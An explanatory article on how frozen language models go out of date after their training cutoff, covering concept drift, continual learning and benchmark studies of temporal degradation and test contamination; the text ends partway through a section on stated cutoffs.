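# How frozen AI models age as the world changes, and whether competition forces agents to keep learning

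## What is a frozen model, and what can change around it?

A frozen model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers set during training, no longer change while people use it. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are frozen. Their developers collect text up to some date, train the model on it, test the result and release it. When legislatures later change tax rates, ministers resign or software companies rename commands, the model's answers still fit the world as its training data described it.

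How quickly such a model ages is a practical matter for anyone who depends on one. It also bears on an argument about the long run, which holds that agents able to keep learning would outcompete agents that have stopped. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

### From training to retirement

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the billions of adjustable numbers inside the function. During pretraining, a program runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training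 text at more than ten trillion tokens.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using examples of good answers and rewards for good behavior. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes the goal of this stage for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an effective assistant whose behavior aligns with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

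After training, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that freezing the model means users get the same one that safety evaluators tested. Conversations with users don't change the weights. For example, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them. A developer may save the conversation and train on it later, but any benefit will be in a different model.

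When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file, loaded from the same pristine copy onto tens of thousands of servers. (Simon Willison reproduced the reply on his blog.) Anthropic has since formally guaranteed, in *Model IDs and versioning*, that it never alters the weights behind an existing model name and that an updated version gets a new name. The guarantee does not cover the systems around the model, such as safety filters, the software that routes requests and the procedure for picking tokens. These can change, and small differences in behavior sometimes follow.

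AI developers replace these models rather than revise them. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 in its place. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to the old model fail after the retirement date, though the company has committed to preserving the model's weights.

### The knowledge cutoff

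A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so a model is already somewhat out of date when it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for that model, a release date of June 9, 2026, and a retirement date no earlier than June 9, 2027. The model's training data was about five months out of date at release and will be about seventeen months out of date by the earliest possible retirement date.

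A single cutoff date also doesn't fully describe what a model was trained on or how reliable its knowledge is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for that model, but according to the company's training summary, its web crawler collected pages until about May 2026 and some data is from as late as August 6. Anthropic has published two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was trained on public information through July 2025, but Anthropic's *Choosing a model* describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

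The gap can be far wider than six months. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. It treated the month a model predicted best as the model's effective cutoff, meaning the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, that month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. For the RedPajama models it fell in 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

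Cheng and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the training data. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of an article can outnumber the latest one. They give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

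A model can be wrong about its own training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models from the outside, then compares its estimates with the developers' dates and the models' own answers. For Claude 3 Opus, the test's latest estimate matched the developer's date of August 2023, but the model's own answer was 2021.

### New questions and new answers

Webb, Hyde and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) that "most machine learning models are static, but the world is dynamic." The world can change in two different ways, which notation helps distinguish.

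Take a tax assistant, a program built on a frozen language model that answers taxpayers' questions. Let x stand for a question, including the taxpayer's circumstances, and y for the correct answer. At any time t, some questions are more common than others, which gives a probability distribution Pₜ(x). Each question also has its correct answer, or a spread of correct answers where the facts leave room, which gives Pₜ(y|x), the probability of y given x. Multiplied together, they describe everything the assistant faces:

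Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y|x)

Distribution shift is any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. It can come from either factor or both.

Suppose the assistant's training data dates from a time when nearly everyone who asked about tax earned a wage. Then people start renting out rooms through apps and trading digital tokens, and they ask how that income is taxed. If the law already covered such income, the mix of questions, P(x), has changed, but the correct answer to a given question, P(y|x), has not.

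Now suppose the legislature raises a tax rate from 20 to 22 percent. A taxpayer types the same question as last year, word for word, but the correct answer is different. This change in P(y|x) is called concept drift. Webb and colleagues also use tax law as their example, since a change in the law changes which attributes mark a taxpayer as compliant.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and says that many recent papers do the same. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses the term only for changes in P(y|x) and calls a change in P(x) "data drift". The narrower usage suits frozen models better, because the two kinds of change harm them in different ways.

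Suppose the assistant gets 2 percent of wage questions wrong and 20 percent of questions about app income. If app income accounts for 5 percent of questions and wages for the rest, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 percent. If app income's share grows to 30 percent, the error rate rises to 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 20 = 7.4 percent. The assistant is no worse at either kind of question, but more of the questions are now about app income, which it was always bad at. Broader training at the outset would have made the increase smaller.

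Concept drift is more harmful. If two in five questions depend on the tax rate, about two in five answers become wrong on the day a new rate takes effect. Having learned the old rate well doesn't protect a model, because it will then repeat that rate more reliably. Webb and colleagues cite earlier work that ranks changes in P(y|x) as the most important kind because a model must be updated to stay accurate after them. They also cite a reply that changes in P(x) matter too, because they can make rare cases common.

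Drift also varies in scope and speed. A new tax rate doesn't affect questions about filing deadlines, and it takes effect overnight, whereas app income spreads over years. Some changes also reverse themselves, so Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between the starting and ending distributions, from the length of the path between them. If the rate goes from 20 to 22 percent and back again, the path is long but the magnitude is zero, and the frozen assistant's answers are correct again without any update.

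*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the word "drift" only for change that nobody could foresee, which excludes regular patterns such as hotter summers and cooler winters. The rush of questions before each year's filing deadline is also a regular pattern, and several years of training data will already contain it.

### Learning after release

The obvious remedy is to let the system go on learning. Continual learning means lasting updates to an AI system during use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes it with a single formula:

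(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for everything the system has stored outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience e might be a batch of finished tasks with feedback on them. The update rule U uses e to turn the old weights and the old store into new ones. If the weights are frozen, the rule becomes (θ, s′) = U(θ, s, e), where only the store changes. An agent can therefore be a continual learner even if the model inside it is frozen.

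The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "continual learning" more narrowly, only for changes to the weights, and treats memory and document retrieval as mere lookup. It makes this distinction because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The phrase "continual learning in the weights" refers to this narrower case.

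A deployed agent has five parts that can take a lasting update.

| Part of the system | A lasting update to the tax assistant |
|---|---|
| Weights | The operator trains the model every night on the day's corrected answers |
| Context (the text the model is currently processing) | One long session stays open, with earlier corrections still in view |
| Stored memories | The assistant saves a note about the new rate and retrieves it when a question calls for it |
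| Surrounding program (often called a scaffold or harness) | A new step checks every figure against the official rate table |
| Tools | The assistant gains a search function for the tax authority's website |

A frozen model can adapt to information in its current input without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context. To last longer, a lesson has to be saved somewhere. The coding agents in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which run on a frozen model, use feedback from program repairs to revise a skill written in plain language, then store it and retrieve it for later tasks. One risk of this method is that a repair rule from one kind of bug can end up in the instructions for another kind, where it does not belong.

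Deployed language models rarely have their weights updated, partly because training on new material can damage what a network already does well. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights, and thinks the work could come to be seen as a turning point. In the test Downes describes, the model was given a broken version of itself to repair, which is a different task from learning new information, such as a year of changes to tax law.

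### Weights, knowledge and goals

"Frozen" can describe at least three things: the weights, the knowledge available to the whole system, or the goals the system pursues. These are often frozen together, but one can stay fixed while another changes.

A model with fixed weights can still use new information. GPT-6 Astra comes as a locked version, but it can search the web and look through files. With a tool like that, the tax assistant can place today's rate table next to the taxpayer's question. In the notation above, x now includes the table, and the correct answer to "what do I owe, given this table?" has not changed. Looking something up turns a change in the answers into a change in the inputs. This works well for a number in a table, but it should work less well for an unfamiliar kind of income, where the reasoning is the hard part and there may be no single fact to find.

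Knowledge can also be kept when a model's weights are replaced. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a company's AI agent that fills its memory with notes over about fifty days of work. A better model then replaces the old one, inherits the notes and compresses them, keeping the lessons of the job.

Goals can stay the same while the weights change, at least on paper. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as three models with different weights, each trained toward the values in Claude's constitution. Whether training produces the same values in each model has to be tested, because using the same document doesn't guarantee it.

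An operator can tell the tax assistant to find every deduction in the morning and to audit returns for the treasury in the afternoon, without changing its weights. The goals that matter over the long run are the ones an agent has across all its tasks, such as giving honest advice within the law. A goal-frozen agent is one whose goals in this sense stay fixed, whether or not its knowledge keeps growing. A human accountant can be like this, learning a new finance act every year for thirty years while still wanting the same thing for clients.

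An agent can learn a great deal without choosing new goals. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts learning agents into five tiers of increasing independence. A fourth-tier agent designs its own investigations and checks its own findings, but the research problem still comes from outside. Only a fifth-tier agent sets its own research goals.

How fast does a frozen model lose value as the world moves away from its training data? And does the answer also apply to an agent that keeps learning and has only its goals frozen? It may not, even though the word "frozen" is used for both. A new tax rate makes the assistant's old answer false without making its aim of giving correct answers obsolete. So if fixed goals are a handicap, the reason has to be something other than stale facts.

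## How much accuracy do language models lose after their training data ends?

Temporal degradation is the fall in a fixed model's performance as its training data gets older. Researchers usually measure it by testing the model on text written after that data ends. In an early example, *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on text up to September 2017, then had it predict news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. The model had 287 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

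Some months' articles are harder to predict than others, so a model could score worse on articles from December 2019 than on those from January 2018 simply because they were harder. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same amount of text, but included documents from 2018 and 2019 (except the test articles). The difference between the two models' scores on the same month's articles shows how much worse the first model did because it was out of date.

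They measured this gap in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point in a text, so lower is better. On the largest news collection, the up-to-date model had a perplexity of 18.4 and the older one 21.3, which is 16 percent higher. The gap was 6 percent on a smaller news collection and 8 percent on scientific abstracts. In all three collections, the gap grew as the test articles got further from September 2017. These percentages are differences in perplexity, not falls in accuracy. A perplexity 16 percent higher means the older model gave the words that actually came next about 14 percent less probability, on (geometric) average.

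The loss was greatest for names and numbers, and it grew faster in politics and sport than in lifestyle articles. For 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", perplexity was about 110, against 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, provided the first use was still in the model's context. A model 60 percent larger predicted better overall but lost accuracy at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed it.

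Lazaridou and colleagues also asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and accuracy was lower the earlier a model's training data ended. When they supplied a 2009 news article and asked about its contents, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on another year of data, so the older model could still understand news from after its training data ended.

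### Forecasting the news

Perplexity is hard to relate to anything a user would notice. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) instead measured the accuracy of answers, using Daily Oracle, a benchmark of forecasting questions generated from each day's news. One question is which state will have the second known US case of bird flu in a human by March 2024.

Every day, a program picks six news articles, three at random and three on the day's biggest stories. A language model summarizes what is new in each article, then writes two true/false and two multiple-choice questions about it, phrased as if the event were still to come. It also invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. A language model then scores each question from zero to two on each of seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Only questions that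 score at least 13 out of 14 are kept. The study used 31,510 of them, dated from January 2020 to December 2024.

Between the start and end of the period, the average accuracy of eight models answering from memory fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true/false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues report these drops of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points as declines of 21.55 and 11.33 percent relative to the starting accuracy. Guessing would give 50 percent on true/false questions and 25 percent on multiple choice, so by the end of 2024 the average model did about as well as guessing on true/false questions and still twice as well as guessing on multiple choice.

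| Model | Knowledge cutoff | True/false, 2020 | True/false, 2024 | Multiple choice, 2020 | Multiple choice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 56.9% | 70.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9% | 56.1% | 50.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 65.1% | 57.0% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 58.7% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 43.3% |
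| Qwen-2-7B | Unknown | 62.4% | 53.0% | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Unknown | 57.6% | 40.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Unknown | 57.8% | 36.0% | 57.4% | 46.3% |

The two models at the bottom of the table make the average fall on true/false questions look larger, because they declined to answer roughly 10 to 30 percent of those questions and each refusal counted as an error. Based on the yearly figures, average accuracy across all eight models falls from 64.4 to 52.5 percent. Without these two models, it still falls from 66.7 to 57.2 percent.

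The five years also mix two tasks, recall and forecasting. If a question's date is before a model's cutoff, the training data may contain the answer, but after the cutoff the model has to forecast. Accuracy usually started falling before the cutoff, probably because the training data contains little about the most recent months. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4 percent a year before its cutoff and 19 percent a year after it, but its true/false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff. Across the five models with known cutoffs and both question types, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons.

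Dai and colleagues then used a search program to give the models the five most relevant news articles for each question. The articles always came from before the question's date, and in some runs from no later than a fixed earlier date. Recent articles often raised accuracy a good deal, but accuracy still declined over the period. Even the newest article came out before the event, so the model still had to forecast, and the wrong articles could lower accuracy. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieved articles than without them.

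In a last test, the models received the article each question came from, so they could read the answer instead of predicting it. Accuracy rose to around 90 percent for most models, but most still did worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of language had become outdated and that retrieval cannot fix this, though questions that became harder over the years could produce the same pattern. *Mind the Gap* found no such effect on reading, but it compared models whose training data ended only a year apart.

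The results also call for caution because four people who checked 60 sampled questions agreed only weakly about their quality, and the newest models had only a few months of questions after their cutoffs. The decline over five years is well documented for these eight models, but the part after the cutoff is much less certain.

### Stronger models, steeper declines

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar benchmark, FreshBench. Its questions come from Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast public events. A typical question asks for President Biden's approval rating on a given day, with ranges as the possible answers. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on questions from before its release with its accuracy on questions from later two-month periods.

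The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 66 percent right before its release and between 36 and 47 percent in the periods after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63 percent to 48 percent in May and June 2024, and then to 23 percent in July and August. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, got 27 percent right before its release and between 18 and 33 percent afterwards, with no steady decline. Zhu and colleagues conclude that newer versions in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families are more capable but lose accuracy faster.

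That doesn't make the older or weaker model a better choice. In July and August 2024, the GPT-4 version was still right 43 percent of the time and Llama-2-7B only 24 percent. A weaker model has less knowledge to lose, and much of GPT-4's early lead probably came from recalling events in its training data. That advantage disappears on questions about later events.

The size of these declines is also uncertain. FreshBench treats a model's release date as its cutoff, although training data usually ends months earlier. Scores also fluctuate, with GPT-4 getting 36 percent in March and April 2024 and 47 percent in the next two months. Dai and colleagues found no clear trend when they tested models on a different collection of questions from forecasting websites. That collection had few older questions, and its mix of topics changed over time.

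In a second part of FreshBench, new BBC articles became harder for models to predict over time, but new Wikipedia articles did not. The articles' subject matter helps explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 500 samples from each source, and it classed 92 percent of the BBC samples as recent in content and 98 percent of the Wikipedia samples as historical. A new Wikipedia article about the history of India, for example, requires little knowledge that a frozen model lacks.

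### Once right or never right

Harm more often comes from people acting on a model's outdated answers than from its forecasts of approval ratings, which few people ask a chatbot for. An outdated answer was once correct, unlike an invented one, but accuracy tests count both as wrong.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguished outdated answers from other errors. They compiled a complete, dated list of the people or companies that had held each of 1,342 positions, such as head of government, football coach or owner of a firm. Then they put 3,511 questions to six small models and checked whether each answer named the correct holder, a past holder or nobody on the list. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2-7B answered Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended. Asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it answered Bilić,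 who does not appear in the club's list of coaches. It also named Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain, though he had left that job before the model's training data ended.

The six models gave 2,989 wrong answers to questions whose answer had changed since training. Only 28 percent of these named a past holder of the post, and the rest matched nobody on the list. The share naming a past holder ranged from 14 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B to 48 percent for Gemma-2-9B. All six models made more errors on facts that had not changed than on facts that had. For a small model asked about obscure posts, outdated knowledge is a smaller problem than never having learned the fact. The largest of the six had 9 billion weights, and bigger models would probably remember more past holders and invent fewer names.

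Outdated answers are rarer in this test but harder to catch. A common error filter flags answers where the model spreads its probability over many alternatives, which suggests a guess. Elbadry and colleagues found that the models were more certain when naming a past holder than when inventing a name. One such filter missed 55 percent of outdated answers, and 31 percent of them came with more confidence than a typical correct answer. Asking again doesn't help much, because the model repeats the same old name. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity did far better at spotting facts that had changed, but it needs training examples with known answers.

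A model's own claims about what it knows are also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what several models claim to know with what they actually know. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B dropped to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still claimed to know about events until the first quarter of 2023. GPT-5 and GPT-4o knew more than they claimed.

### Old medicine and old law

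An outdated medical answer can have real evidence behind it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the European guideline on urothelial cancer. The 2024 version recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan, but the 2025 version dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model trained on the earlier version could still recommend the drug and give reasons that were sound in 2024.

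The 2025 study *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models with 363 multiple-choice questions about the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the second version, scored well below the newer GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored above 90 percent. The study attributes the gap to fresher training data. That is plausible, especially since three quite different models scored so similarly, but newer models differ from older ones in much more than their cutoffs.

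Models with later cutoffs still give some outdated medical advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes compiled 512 medical questions on which the scientific verdict had changed, and all eight models they tested gave some outdated answers.

Law allows a cleaner test, because a new rule takes effect on a known day. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair studied German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026). In one of their questions, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. German law required a signed letter until January 1, 2025, when email became sufficient, so a model that applies the old rule wrongly tells the tenant that the objection is invalid.

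They wrote 115 such questions with the help of a language model, all about legal changes after November 1, 2024, and legal experts checked each one. Two models with earlier training cutoffs answered the questions from memory, then with web search, and then with the relevant statutes supplied. To supply the statutes, the software found the date in the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that day.

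| | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome from memory | 40% | 24% |
| Correct outcome with web search | 47% | 63% |
| Correct outcome with dated statutes | 83% | 83–87% |
| Refusals from memory, out of 115 | 0 | 22 |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40 percent is no better than guessing. Neither model gave a fully correct line of legal reasoning from memory. Supplying the right statutes raised accuracy by 43 points for ChatGPT-5.1 and by about 60 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models lacked the new rule but could mostly do the legal reasoning once they had the current text. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, even though the prompt told it to decline when it had too little information.

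An answer based on an older version of a law can still be right, depending on when the events happened. Prior and colleagues wrote another 113 questions about past events to which an older version of a statute applies. One involves a blood test that police ordered in March 2017, a few months before their powers changed. From memory, ChatGPT-5.2 got the right outcome in 50 percent of these questions and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35 percent. When given statutes with dates, they reached at least 73 and 79 percent, respectively. With web search, ChatGPT-5.2 got 47 percent right. Search generally worked better for recent events than for older ones.

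These results cover six German statutes, and another language model graded the answers. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers and mostly agreed with the model's grades.

### Models released in 2026

Retraining on newer data often fails to fix outdated answers. The best evidence comes from Vietnam, which on July 1, 2025 cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units, or wards, with 3,321. Millions of addresses became outdated that day. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test 67 models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

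They first checked which models had learned of the reform by asking for the new province of 80 old addresses, in questions that mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed by getting at least half right. They then asked the same questions without mentioning the reform. Fourteen of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11 percent of the time, and usually answered as if nothing had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most, with 41 of 80 right.

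These models had the new fact but still gave the old one by default, probably because old pages outnumber new ones in the training data. Cheng and colleagues found the same cause for effective cutoffs.

Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised some models' accuracy from almost zero to 100 percent. The date helped much less when it appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. There, 10 of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These follow-up tests used just 80 addresses and one run per model.

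Telling a model the date helps only if the model already knows what changed. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could each name the successor of all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name. But when a question mentioned the reform and asked for a particular ward's new name, they were right only 40, 65 and 46 percent of the time, respectively. The province mergers were national news, while few web pages mention any one ward.

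On the full set of 7,995 questions, seven small models that lacked knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers about half the time and correct ones about a third of the time. This share of outdated answers is much higher than Elbadry and colleagues found in small models, partly because many of the Vietnamese questions were multiple choice and listed the old answer as an option. On a smaller set of questions, the small models were given both an old and a new passage and still gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time. Five models that had that knowledge, most of them larger, gave outdated answers at most 5 percent of the time on the same test.

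## Is the passage of time really what causes the decline?

A frozen model can score lower on newer questions for at least three reasons. The world may have changed, so some answers the model learned are now wrong. Older test questions or their answers may have leaked into the training data (called test leakage or contamination), making the model's scores on those questions too high. Or the training data may have covered recent events thinly. People keep writing about an event for years, so when a developer collects the data, the web contains much less about the last few months than it eventually will.

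All three could happen to the tax assistant. If a tax rate rises, an answer that was right becomes wrong. If an old accountancy exam was online with its answers, the assistant may do better on that exam than on this year's, even though its ability hasn't declined. If the legislature passed a law six weeks before the training data ended, the data may include only a handful of pages about it. The assistant then has too little information about that law even when first released, and a replacement with a later cutoff will have the same problem with a newer law. All three effects could contribute to the falling curves in Daily Oracle and FreshBench.

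### Questions the models had seen before

Programming contests provided early evidence of leakage, because their problems have known dates and difficulty ratings. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that for problems from before the GPT models' cutoff in September 2021, the models did better on those that also appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This held even after the analysis allowed for difficulty. For later problems, appearing on GitHub made no significant difference.

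In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4 percent of programming problems from 2020 but only 63.8 percent of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. On altered versions of the same problems, its scores work out to 44.2 and 40.7 percent, a drop of 3.5 points. Leakage of the original problems into the training data probably explains much of the difference between the original and altered scores. But the altered problems must also be harder for other reasons, because GPT-4o scored 23.1 points higher on the original 2024 problems than on the altered ones, even though the originals came out after its stated training cutoff of October 2023.

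Leakage can also change how models rank. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions, then on 94 questions free of leakage. Claude Opus dropped from second place to ninth, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Leakage may have contributed to the steeper declines of stronger models in FreshBench.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that a drop in scores after the cutoff, which many researchers treat as a sign of leakage, can depend on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had the model o4-mini write questions based on theorems in them. A theorem doesn't become false, so a changing world could not explain any decline. After filtering, 1,643 questions remained, each with one correct answer that took several steps of reasoning to reach.

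Eight models, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, answered these questions slightly better for papers from after their cutoffs than for earlier ones. The researchers also blanked out five terms in each of 400 of the papers' abstracts and asked three of the eight models to fill them in. On this task, the models were less accurate for papers from after their cutoffs. The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, both in their original wording and after o4-mini rephrased the questions.

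| Type of question | Models tested | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI from theorems | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in abstracts of the same papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier collection | 3 | −3.5 to −5.3 |
| News events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| News events, rephrased | 3 | +2.8 to −5.0 |

Rephrasing had a clearer effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done markedly worse on problems from after their training cutoffs, but the clear decline disappeared when o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems so that the same code still solved them.

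Zhang and colleagues suggest that questions help a model recall a training document when they copy its wording, but not when they reword it. They tested this on OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public, with 40 papers known to be in that data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Out of 10,000 documents, this method ranked the source paper first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, which copied the paper's wording, but for only 17.5 percent of the reworded, AI-written ones.

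So a model's scores can drop after the cutoff because it can't recall particular texts, even if it reasons as well as before. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the absence of a drop doesn't rule out leakage, because a model may have read a paper and still get no help from it on a reworded question. The results also don't show that frozen models stay current, because theorems don't go out of date. On the news questions, where rewording can't supply facts the model never had, GPT-4o-mini still lost 5.0 points after rephrasing, compared with 7.6 before.

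The small improvement on theorem questions is also hard to interpret. The researchers think recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier and could hide a decline.

### Old and new versions of software

Software lets researchers test changed and unchanged facts side by side. A library is a package of ready-made code that programmers use through an interface (API), which fixes each function's name and inputs. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 versions of three popular Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated stable interfaces, which were identical in every version, from changing ones, which developers added, removed or modified.

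Thirteen models had to complete real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's inputs from memory. On stable interfaces, scores were almost the same for every version of a library, but on changing interfaces they fell toward the newest versions. If the newer questions had been harder overall, or if leaked code had inflated the scores for older versions, the stable scores should have fallen too.

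The researchers compared each version's release date with each model's cutoff. For models with cutoffs inside the period, scores on changing interfaces fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, so more than a third of the decline came before the cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every version in the test, but they also did worse on changing interfaces, and the gap widened toward the newest versions.

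Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training, not on whether the version came out before or after the cutoff. A three-year-old version has had three years to accumulate projects and tutorials, but a three-month-old version has few, partly because many programmers are slow to upgrade. On this view, exposure falls for some time before reaching zero at the cutoff.

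The three models with late cutoffs are the best evidence for this. The flat scores on stable interfaces are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because a model can learn a stable interface from old code and still know it in later versions. The researchers also inferred exposure from release dates instead of counting examples in the training data, which is secret for most of these models. Recently added functions may also be more specialized than older ones.

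The pattern persisted in larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. Three Qwen3.5 models, the largest about eleven times the size of the smallest, declined at almost the same rate. For GPT-5.1, the gap between stable and changing interfaces in PyTorch grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest. With step-by-step reasoning, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7. Telling the models which version to use barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for 16,444 code-completion tasks and never used it, although every prompt named the version.

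### New medical guidelines

Models also decline gradually on questions about medical guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent.

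Accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest this may be because doctors and researchers have cited older guidelines many more times, so the training data contains more about them. The lack of a sharp drop may also be because new guidelines often formalize evidence that journals published earlier, so a model may be able to pick the new recommendation without having seen the guideline.

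The exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, which leaves an average of 38 questions per year, so a modest drop at the cutoff would be hard to see. The test also covers only recommendations that changed, and without unchanged ones for comparison, it can't show whether questions from recent guidelines are simply harder.

Exposure also can't fully explain what models know about medicine. When the researchers asked what an older guideline had recommended, models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on current recommendations, even though the older text had been around for longer. Models may have learned both recommendations without learning which year each belongs to.

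### When the stated cutoff misleads

These comparisons all depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, and the date the developer gives can be unreliable. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen because nobody could reliably have known the answers before the events. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 and uses an algorithm to look for dates when the average score shifts.

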